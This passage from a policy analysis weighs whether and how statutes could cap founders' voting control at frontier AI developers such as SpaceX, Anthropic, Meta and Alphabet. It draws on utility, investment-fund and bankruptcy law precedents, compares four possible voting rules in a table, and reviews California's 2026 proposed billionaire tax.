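This argument does distinguish AI from other industries. The founder of a car maker can waste investors' money or sell unsafe cars, but cannot replace nearly everyone who might refuse an order. It is less clear that a cap on votes would help. A chief executive with no extra votes has the same access to the company's systems as one with 80% of the votes. A person willing to defy a government would hardly yield to a shareholder vote. A cap would also leave the developer as powerful as before relative to the rest of society.

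A cap would be most useful earlier, when directors start to worry about a leader who still obeys the law. According to Davis, SpaceX's charter lets only a majority of the Class B votes remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chair, and Musk holds that majority, so worried directors could not dismiss him. Hadshar favours strengthening many checks and balances at once, and a board's power to dismiss the chief executive would be one of them. But this is a better argument for making leaders removable than for any particular limit on votes. A founder limited to 45% of the votes could still win nearly every election if many small shareholders didn't vote.

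Some critics make a broader comparison with politics. Davis quotes a 1946 American document from occupied Germany, which said that political democracy "cannot long survive the disappearance of economic democracy". Adams and Ferreira observe that dual-class shares have spread while democratic institutions have weakened, but this coincidence is weak evidence that the two are linked. The officials in Germany were breaking up cartels and monopolies, which reduces the power of companies themselves, whereas a voting cap only divides that power among more people.

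A closer precedent is the East India Company, which Edmund Burke called "a state in disguise of a merchant" (quoted in Shill). By the 1780s no shareholder could cast more than four votes, however much stock they held. This limit was not enough to control a company with an army, and in 1784 the British Parliament put the company's political and military decisions under a government board.

### Control that outlasts the reasons for it

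Even an admirable founder may change. Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection to permanent control is mostly about skill, but at an AI developer the public also has to trust the founder's intentions. If a founder has a 2% chance each year of becoming unfit to hold such power, the chance is 13% over seven years and 45% over thirty. The founder's job may change even faster, since someone whom investors trusted in 2026 to sell chatbots and coding tools could later direct systems that do most of the world's research.

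A sunset provision is the natural answer in other industries, but it may be too slow for AI. A seven-year sunset at a company that listed in 2026 would take effect in 2033, and if developers are right about how soon AI will improve itself, some of the most important decisions will come before then. That favours a cap that applies from the first day.

But rapid AI development also weakens the objection to permanent control. If the most important decisions come soon, the founder who makes them will be much the same person investors and employees trust today. The risk that a founder will decline with age, or that an heir nobody chose will take over, matters most if AI develops slowly.

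### Would shareholders choose less safety?

Anthropic defends founder control as a way to protect safety. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' stock was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders' pressure. The Next Web adds that Anthropic has long connected such protection with its safety mission.

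The founders' small stake supports this defence. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose that delaying a model for more testing would cost the company a tenth of that revenue, or about $1.7 billion, all of it profit. The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, so they would lose about $170 million and the other shareholders about $1.5 billion. Founders who thought the testing was worth more than $170 million to the world would delay, while shareholders who cared only about returns would not. With a small stake, founders bear little of the loss whether they use their control to protect the public or to take private benefits.

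The law, however, cannot give control only to founders who will use it well. Fan and Nguyen find that safety concerns also motivated the original structure of xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and has a single controller. Allowing founder control at every developer protects founders who are less careful than their shareholders as well as those who are more careful. A cap has the reverse problem, because it would also limit founders who want to spend more on safety.

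Competitors, as well as shareholders, press a developer to move quickly. While Anthropic was still private, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes co-founder Jared Kaplan telling TIME that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company reasoned that a pause by one developer would leave AI development to those with the weakest protections. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

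That reasoning may be right, but voting control does not protect founders from competitors. The founders changed the commitment before they had public shareholders to satisfy. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making slower development conditional on the whole industry slowing down, and as playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which fits its defence better than the founders' extra votes do. The trust elects most of the board, so shareholders angry about an expensive delay could not replace a majority of the directors even if the founders had no extra votes. Unlike the founders, the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the result. A cap could limit the founders' votes and leave the trust in place.

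Someone would still need to hold the trust to its purpose, and outside shareholders would struggle to do so. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must hold 10% of the voting power, excluding the founders' special share and any shares owned by the trustees, for a year. At the offering price, that stake is worth roughly $100 billion. All the buyers in the public offering combined would probably fall just short of it. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can enforce the agreement without meeting the threshold, but they are the parties an outsider would most likely want to sue.

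### Who would get the votes instead?

A cap would shift votes from founders to other shareholders. At most large American companies, many of those votes would go to BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, whose funds together own about a quarter of the average company, according to Davis. BlackRock owns 6.1% of Alphabet, a stake worth roughly $130 billion, but has only 2.5% of the votes. Giving every share an equal vote would more than double BlackRock's share of the votes. Asset managers have duties to the people whose money they invest, not to the public.

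At Anthropic, a strict rule of one share, one vote would help its business partners most. Amazon and Google would each have more votes than all seven founders together, and Google develops rival models. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies equipment and offers to finance it, also bought about $1 billion of the stock. People who fear concentrated power in AI might reasonably prefer that the founders keep control. A rule that limited only the founders' special share would not shift votes to the partners, because their shares have no votes while they hold them.

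Unlike founders, index funds have a financial reason to care about harm to others. Suppose a risky release would add $20 billion to a developer's value but cost other listed companies $100 billion. A fund that owned 5% of every listed company would gain $1 billion on the developer and lose $5 billion on the others. A founder who owned 40% of the developer and no other shares would gain $8 billion. But the fund's interests match the public's only when harm lowers share prices. If AI put many people out of work and companies' profits rose, the fund would gain.

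These funds can oppose managers but rarely do. In 2021 they helped a small investment firm, Engine No. 1, put three of its candidates on Exxon's board over concerns about its climate strategy. Texas later withdrew money from BlackRock and sued Vanguard, which promised to stay passive, according to Davis. A government that liked a particular AI founder could put similar pressure on the funds.

The case for a cap does not depend on shareholders being wise, however, because spreading votes widely makes it harder for any one holder to misuse them. An asset manager that helps to dismiss a chief executive does not gain control of the company's models. Spreading votes also makes it harder for any holder to insist on safety, so the public would still need other protection.

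### Would rules on conduct work better?

Rules on conduct can apply to every developer, including Microsoft and Amazon, which have no controlling founder. A cap would not affect either company, even if it built the world's most dangerous model.

Sharma proposes three tests for a developer's safety commitments, which a legislature could turn into duties:

- The company names who can pause a release, what evidence triggers a pause and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause records the reasons before the release.
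- The board checks that the company can afford a delay, for instance by modelling what 90 days would cost.
- Managers who bypass a safeguard face clear consequences.

A developer's internal decisions about risk affect the danger more directly than voting rights do. At Anthropic, for instance, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. Neither decision involves a shareholder vote.

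But rules that apply when a company releases a model can miss what the company does with it beforehand. *AI Behind Closed Doors* treats that period as the most worrying, and outsiders are unlikely to detect a violation then unless the law requires reports or inspections. Fines also have less effect on a founder whom nobody can dismiss. Other shareholders bore most of the cost of Facebook's $5 billion privacy fine. At Zuckerberg's present stake of 13%, his share would have been about $650 million, and he kept his job. A rule works better if a leader can lose control of the company for breaking it, which is an argument for combining the two approaches, or at least for making sure that directors can dismiss someone who breaks the rules.

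### Private and foreign developers

A cap on listed companies would give founders a reason to stay private. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from private investors by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That is more than the company estimates it then raised from its listing and the private sale alongside it, which was about $117 billion after costs. Renta complains that the SEC is also making it easier to stay private by letting companies raise money from ordinary savers.

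Private companies have to disclose much less to the public than listed ones. Ellen Aprill, the scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company like OpenAI is governed because it does not have to publish much. A cap that covered only listed developers could make founder control harder to see without making it less common. Extending the cap to private developers would address this, but it would interfere with contracts between founders and professional investors, who need less protection than public shareholders.

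No American cap could reach a developer that operates entirely abroad. DeepSeek's founder reportedly controls about 84% of the company, so even a Chinese law that tied votes to ownership would leave him in charge. There is little evidence for the objection that a cap would handicap American developers against such rivals. Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, and they still spent more than founder-controlled Meta in 2025.

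The risk is greater at younger companies that need outside money. If every share has an equal vote, founders lose some control each time the company sells stock to pay for computing power, so some would choose to grow more slowly. Slower growth is a serious loss to someone who wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but a benefit to someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

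### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's crisis is the best test of whether formal control decides who runs an AI developer. The non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman held no shares directly and investors could not vote to overrule the directors, so the board's legal control was as complete as Musk's is at SpaceX.

Altman's removal from OpenAI lasted four days. He returned after more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs.

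This suggests that a cap would achieve less than its supporters hope. If a company cannot function without its staff, and the staff would leave with the chief executive, the chief executive is hard to remove under any voting rules. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that the directors meant to guard OpenAI's mission ended up harming safety, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. He also doubts that the foundation's current veto over safety will make much difference, and thinks OpenAI may ask the state attorneys general to loosen their agreement if its structure hinders a listing.

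But OpenAI's directors were at least able to remove Altman, who then had to negotiate his return with them. Those negotiations led to a new board and an independent review. Directors at SpaceX could not have removed their chief executive. They would also have needed a better case than the one OpenAI's directors gave their staff.

OpenAI's employees decided the outcome of its 2023 crisis. If AI takes over most of the work at frontier developers, a board that dismisses a chief executive will have much less to fear from a staff revolt, and so will a founder who ignores the staff's objections. Legal control would then matter more than it did at OpenAI, and so would a limit on it. If developers continue to depend on their employees, a cap may change little, but the employees will still be able to refuse to cooperate, and there will be less reason to treat AI differently from other industries.

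## How could a statute cap founder control at AI developers?

Congress could cap founder control at AI developers, because the 1990 court decision limited only what the SEC can do without new legislation. Congress has already regulated how utility holding companies, investment funds and companies leaving bankruptcy distribute votes. Those statutes differ in how much they leave to a regulator's judgement and in whether they affect votes that people already hold, and anyone drafting a cap for AI developers would have to settle both questions.

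### Three statutes that regulated votes

In the 1920s a few groups controlled much of the American electricity industry through pyramids of companies. Someone who owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, controls the third with only 13% of its equity, even if every share carries one vote. Samuel Insull's utility group, one of the largest pyramids, collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors.

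Section 11(b)(2) of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required the SEC to break up these structures. After a hearing, the SEC had to order whatever steps would stop a group from being needlessly complicated or distributing votes "unfairly or inequitably" (Justia). The act didn't define a fair distribution, so the SEC and the courts worked it out case by case. In *In re Jacksonville Gas* (vLex), the company's stock had no equity behind it but still carried all the votes. The judge called this "an obvious inequity" and said the votes belonged with the creditors, who were now the real owners.

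A holding company could propose its own plan, which a federal court would enforce once the SEC had approved it. Judge Staley described this route in a case about the United Corporation. The SEC could also impose a solution, as it did when it ordered two holding companies in the middle of one large pyramid to dissolve, according to the First Circuit's *American Power & L. Co. v. Securities and Ex. Com'n* (1944). The Supreme Court upheld the orders in 1946. Congress passed the act in 1935 and repealed it in 2005.

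The 1935 act is the closest precedent for a cap that applies to only one industry, since section 11(b)(2) covered only registered utility holding companies and their subsidiaries, according to an opinion published by FindLaw. But the act targeted a structure that had already failed on a large scale, and founder control at AI developers has not yet done so.

Section 18(i) of the Investment Company Act of 1940 leaves much less to judgement, because it requires almost every share that a mutual fund or similar company issues to carry the same vote as every other voting share. Before the act, some sponsors controlled funds in which the public had put nearly all the money, and used that money to help their own businesses. The rule applied only to shares that funds issued after the act passed. Preferred shareholders, who are paid before ordinary ones, can also elect at least two directors, according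 to the text on GovInfo.

The SEC enforces the 1940 act, but investors have also sued under it. In 2023 a federal appeals court in New York sided with Saba Capital, a hedge fund, and held that several funds had broken the equal-votes rule by restricting the votes of anyone who bought more than a certain percentage of their shares. A cap on one holder's votes is therefore different from one share, one vote, and a statute that included both would have to specify which prevails.

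Section 1123(a)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code, as reproduced by Justia, requires a company reorganising in bankruptcy to have a new charter that prohibits issuing non-voting equity and provides "an appropriate distribution" of power among the voting classes. Creditors often receive shares in place of the money they are owed, and the rule makes it harder for the old managers to give them shares without voting rights. According to legislative notes on CounselStack, the rule comes from an earlier bankruptcy law.

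A judge enforces this by refusing to confirm a plan that breaks the code, as ABI explains for the neighbouring rule on choosing directors. But the Ninth Circuit has held that the ban on non-voting stock forbids only issuing new non-voting securities. Tseng describes the case, in which a shareholder objected to a plan that let the remaining directors, rather than the shareholders, fill any vacancy on the board. A drafter who wants existing shares to vote would therefore need to include that requirement explicitly.

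### Which companies would the cap cover?

The simplest approach is to borrow the definition of a covered developer from state AI safety laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Those thresholds would probably cover every large American developer discussed so far, including Microsoft and Amazon.

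The definition would need two changes. It would have to cover any company that controls a developer, because Musk's votes are in SpaceX rather than its subsidiary xAI. It would also need a grace period, because losing control of a company that unexpectedly crosses the threshold is a much larger burden for its founder than publishing a safety framework is for the company. Without a delay, a founder whose company is close to $500 million in revenue would have a reason to hold back sales or divide the business.

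Neither state threshold depends on whether a company is listed, so a cap that used them would cover OpenAI. Covering private developers would also remove a reason for them to stay off the stock market. But private investors commonly negotiate vetoes and board seats for their own class of shares, and a rule of one share, one vote could cancel those protections along with the founder's extra votes. As a compromise, a statute could apply only a ceiling on votes while a company is private and require one share, one vote once it lists.

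A statute that exempted existing structures would leave out SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic, which account for nearly all the founder control the law is about. Covering only new shares, as the 1940 act did, would do little more. Congress could instead give companies a few years to comply and bar them from issuing new stock until they do. That would put more pressure on Anthropic, which has needed a lot of outside capital, than on Meta, which can fund more of its growth from profits.

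Founders who lost votes would probably sue, arguing that the government had taken their property without compensation. The 1946 decision offers a drafter some support but does not settle the question, because investors in a dissolved utility pyramid received other assets or securities in exchange, whereas a founder who loses extra votes may receive nothing.

### Who would enforce it?

A state would struggle to enforce a cap on companies chartered elsewhere. In 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply a California rule that would have given one class of shareholders a separate vote on a merger, because the company was incorporated in Delaware. If a state capped votes at companies chartered there, they could reincorporate in another state. A federal statute would avoid both problems.

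The SEC is the obvious federal enforcer because it already collects information on who holds the votes, but case-by-case orders like those under the 1935 act could take too long. A faster design would void votes above the cap automatically and let any shareholder ask a federal court for a recount. The statute should state that right expressly, because appeals courts have disagreed about whether investors can sue under the 1940 act. It should also override bylaws that require arbitration, or SpaceX's shareholders might be unable to use that right.

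### Four rules at four companies

The practical effect of a cap depends on its form more than on how strict it sounds. These are four possible versions:

- **10:1 limit:** no voting share can carry more than ten times the votes of another.
- **Seven-year sunset:** supervoting shares become ordinary ones seven years after a company lists, even if it listed before the law passed.
- **One share, one vote:** every common share gets one vote, including shares that now have none.
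- **25% ceiling:** a holder's votes above a quarter of the total don't count, and founders who act together count as one holder.

The table shows the founders' share of the general vote under each rule, if nobody buys or sells shares.

| Rule | SpaceX: Musk | Meta: Zuckerberg | Alphabet: Page and Brin | Anthropic: seven founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (today) | 82% | 61% | 52% | About 57% |
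| 10:1 limit | 82% | 61% | 52% | About 13% |
| Seven-year sunset | 82% until June 2033, then about 46% | 13% at once | About 11% at once | About 57% until November 2033, then 13% |
| One share, one vote | About 46% | 13% | Up to about 11% | Roughly 10% |
| 25% ceiling | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

**The 10:1 limit** would change nothing at SpaceX, Meta or Alphabet, because their supervoting shares already carry ten votes each. It would affect Alphabet only if the law treated non-voting shares as a breach of the ratio.

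At Anthropic, the limit would reduce the founders' special share from 50.1% of the vote to ten votes among billions. But the founders could ask to swap their ordinary shares for ten-vote ones. If they own a tenth of the company and a third of its stock is non-voting, the swap would give them more than 60% of the votes. The stock exchanges' ban on midstream recapitalisations should prevent this unless the statute overrides it. Even if the swap were allowed, the founders might later lose their majority, because giving away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do, would leave them with less than a quarter of the votes.

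A seven-year sunset counted from listing would first affect the companies that listed earliest. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so their seven years are over, while SpaceX and Anthropic would be unaffected until 2033. If Congress counted from the date of the law instead, it would treat all four alike, but control would not end at any of them until 2033 at the earliest.

A **one-share, one-vote** rule would hardly loosen Musk's control of SpaceX. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that he can vote about 6.07 billion of its 13.08 billion shares, or 46%. That includes 1.30 billion restricted shares, which he can vote before he has earned them. If the law also barred him from voting unearned shares, he would still have just over 40% of the votes.

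An Austrian news report on Musk's August filing, trend.at's *Pflichtmitteilung* (2026), gives his stake as 48.4%. Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* explains that this figure also counts 350 million shares he could buy through options. Whichever figure is right, he would win most shareholder votes. With 46%, he would lose only if at least 86% of all the other votes went against him, and many shareholders never vote.

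The same rule would leave Anthropic's founders with about a tenth of the votes, and Zuckerberg with 13%. (The Tax Foundation puts Page and Brin's ownership at 11.3%. Their ten-vote shares alone are about 6% of Alphabet, so their share of the votes could be lower than the table shows.) One share, one vote therefore takes the least voting power from the founder who has the most personal power. This makes sense if the aim is to have founders bear the cost of their decisions, but not if it is to stop one person from controlling a frontier developer.

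**The 25% ceiling** is the only one of the four that would end Musk's dominance. Founders would still have influence, since someone with 25% of the votes needs just over a third of the rest for a majority.

At SpaceX, a voting ceiling alone would give a few other shareholders power far beyond their stake. People other than Musk hold up to half a billion Class B shares, which carry ten votes each but make up less than 4% of the company. If Musk were limited to 25%, these holders would have around 30% of the general vote, and together with Musk they would have a majority. If the ceiling also applied to the separate Class B election, they could choose most of the board. To prevent this, the statute would have to abolish such separate elections or combine the ceiling with one share, one vote.

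A cap on anyone's power to choose directors would also weaken bodies that are meant to restrain founders, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation. An exemption for independent trusts and charities would preserve their power, but a founder could set up a trust and fill it with friends. The law would need to test independence by looking at who appoints the trustees and whether the trustees have any financial interest.

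### Voting together and sharing a company

A founder could evade a cap on voting power by giving shares to relatives or allies who agree to vote the same way. The usual safeguard is to add up the votes of everyone who acts together. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 defined a holding company as one that "directly or indirectly owns, controls, or holds with power to vote" at least 10% of a utility's votes (reproduced by the SEC Historical Society, 1940). The SEC could also find that a smaller holder had a controlling influence.

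These rules work less well when allies have no agreement but tend to vote alike. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, runs Valor Equity Partners, whose funds hold about 503 million SpaceX shares. Subsidiaries of xAI have agreed to pay Valor about $20 billion to lease computing equipment. Under one share, one vote, Musk would have 46.4% of the votes and Valor 3.8%, which is just over half in total. Valor might well vote against Musk on some matters, and it would be unfair to count its votes as his without evidence of an arrangement, but not counting them could leave him with a working majority.

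Founders can also hold votes through a company that they own together, as Anthropic's do through the Founder LLC described in *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If the law divided the LLC's 50.1% of the votes among its seven members, each would have about 7%, far below a 25% ceiling. If it treated only the LLC as a holder, the founders could dissolve it and hold their votes separately. The law would have to add together all votes that people have agreed to direct jointly, whatever legal form they use. Page and Brin each have about 26% of Alphabet's votes, so a 25% ceiling that counted them separately would still leave them with about half the votes between them.

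GovInfo's *Proxies; voting trusts; circular ownership*, a section of the 1940 act, covers related devices. In circular ownership, two companies own shares in each other, so whoever runs both can use each company's money to control the other. Tesla owns about 19 million SpaceX shares, less than 1% of SpaceX and too few to matter. But if the two companies exchanged large blocks of stock, Musk could influence the votes attached to shares bought with other shareholders' money. A statute could bar a company from voting its shares in a developer if the same person runs both.

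### Control without extra votes

A cap on shareholder votes achieves little if founders can control the board by other means. At SpaceX, Class B shareholders have a separate power to veto Musk's dismissal, certain mergers and changes to their own rights. A cap would therefore need to cover the right to name directors and invalidate clauses that make a leader's dismissal depend on that leader's consent.

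A company can also get around a ratio limit by issuing non-voting stock. If the founder's shares and some of the public's shares have one vote each, the company satisfies a 10:1 rule no matter how many non-voting shares it sells. Congress could copy the Bankruptcy Code's ban on issuing such stock. But it may want an exception for business partners such as Amazon and Google, whose Anthropic shares normally gain votes only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

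A founder can use a pyramid of companies to control a developer with a minority of its equity, even if every share in each company has one vote. For example, a founder who owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of a developer controls the developer with 26% of its equity. A statute could prevent this by tracing ownership through the chain and limiting the founder's votes in the developer to that 26%. The percentage is easy to calculate for a simple pyramid, but much harder if the companies in it also own other businesses.

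Founders could also move the company abroad and keep its New York listing, because the exchanges defer to foreign companies' home-country law on voting rights. To prevent this, Congress could apply the cap to any developer that sells shares or AI services in the United States, wherever it is incorporated. A company could then avoid the cap only by giving up American customers and investors, which few would do. Other countries might object to Congress rewriting their companies' charters, and might impose their own rules on American developers in response.

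### One vote per share on safety matters

A narrower statute could leave founders in charge of the business and remove their extra votes only on safety matters. Hong Kong similarly removes extra votes on independent directors and changes to a company's constitution. But shareholders seldom vote on safety, so Congress would have to create such votes. It could, for example, require shareholder approval before a developer weakened its published safety framework, or let shareholders elect the directors who sit on its safety committee.

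Requiring approval only to weaken safety rules would avoid part of the objection that shareholders might choose less safety than the founder. The founder could tighten the rules alone but would need other people's consent to loosen them. Outside shareholders might still consent if they expected to profit. Giving each share one vote would probably not be enough at SpaceX either, because Musk would have 46% of the votes. It would work better to exclude the controller from these votes, as Hong Kong does for deals in which the controller has an interest.

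A shareholder vote on releasing a model would also be slow and public. A listed company needs weeks to hold a shareholder meeting, and shareholders cannot judge a risk assessment without details that might help attackers or competitors. Shareholders are better suited to electing a director to the safety committee than to approving a model's release.

### An ownership floor

Congress could instead make ownership floors compulsory, as some of the research on founders' stakes favours.

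A 10% floor would let Musk and Zuckerberg keep their votes, but Page and Brin would each fall below it. Anthropic's seven founders would be close to 10% if the law counted them together, but far below it if counted separately. Only Musk would meet a 20% floor.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their equity. If a statute required founders to hold a minimum stake to keep voting control, they could lose control by honoring those pledges. The statute could count donated shares toward the minimum for a few years, but this would weaken the reason for having one, which is that founders who control a company should share in its financial losses.

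The law would also have to specify which shares count toward a minimum ownership requirement. Musk's restricted shares alone come to almost 10% of SpaceX. If they counted, he could sell nearly all his other shares and still meet a 10% minimum, mostly with shares he might never earn.

### Taxing founders by their votes

A tax would let founders keep their control but make them pay for it. California came close to testing this in 2026, possibly by accident. Proposition 40, a ballot measure, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* includes a presumption that a taxpayer's share of a business is at least as large as their share of its votes.

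Fox (2026), in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*, pointed out that some founders might therefore pay far more than 5% of the value of their shares. Suppose a founder owns 13% of a company worth $1 trillion and has 61% of the votes. A 5% tax on the stake would be $6.5 billion. If the tax applied to 61% of the company's market value instead, the founder would owe $30.5 billion, or 23% of the stake's value.

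Commentators disagree about whether the measure would have worked this way. The presumption did not apply to publicly traded assets, which the measure valued at their market price. Walczak argued in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests* that supervoting shares are not publicly traded, even when the company is, because nobody can sell them on an exchange with their extra votes. In a memo described in TaxProf Blog's *Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares of Publicly Traded Companies* (2026), four academics, including the economist Emmanuel Saez, replied that this was a misreading. Walczak accepted that they had not intended to tax votes and that the state's tax agency might well agree with them, but said the measure's wording suggested otherwise.

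Walczak's reading is closer to the measure's text, but the larger estimates of the tax overlook how it valued businesses that weren't publicly traded. It replaced their market value with book value plus 7.5 times average annual profits. If the trillion-dollar company had a book value of $200 billion and average profits of $40 billion, the formula would value it at $500 billion, and the founder's bill would be about $15 billion instead of $30.5 billion. Either the founder or the state could replace the formula's figure with an appraisal, given clear and convincing evidence that the figure was badly wrong. Walczak warned that penalties of up to 40% of any underpaid tax would make founders nervous about using an appraisal.

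Founders of private companies had more reason to worry because the presumption clearly applied to them. Dunshee (2026), writing for the law firm Cooley, said the presumption could change how companies approach shares with unequal votes.

A one-time tax is a poor way to limit control, however, because the founder pays once and keeps the votes. If the founder in the example sold 3% of the company to pay the larger bill, the remaining 10% in ten-vote shares would still carry 53% of the votes. The founder would then control the company while bearing less of any loss. An annual tax on votes in excess of ownership would give founders a continuing reason to surrender the extra votes, and could be set at zero for those who accepted a sunset provision. But the richest founders, including those whose control worries critics most, could afford to pay it.

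A state tax also misses founders who live elsewhere, such as Musk in Texas. At least six well-known billionaires left California as the proposal made headlines, according to OccupySF's *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things*.

### What happened to the California proposal

California voters rejected Proposition 40, a proposed billionaire tax, by 52.8% to 47.2% in November 2026 (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Opponents spent more than ten times as much as supporters. Google co-founder Sergey Brin donated heavily to the opposing campaign, and Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed the measure (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*).

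The result is weak evidence of what voters think about founder control, because the campaign was mainly about healthcare funding and whether rich taxpayers would leave. Supporters had offered in June to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still considered the tax flawed.

Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which prohibits new state taxes on personal property such as business holdings and financial assets. Billionaires provided most of its funding, about $159 million, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). California's legislature cannot override it, so a tax on founders' shares, whether based on their value or their votes, would need another ballot measure. The healthcare workers' union behind Proposition 40 says it plans to try again in 2028.

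Other states could adopt such a tax, though founders could leave those states too. Congress could tax founders in every state, but opponents would argue that a wealth tax is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. That objection would not apply to a cap on votes.
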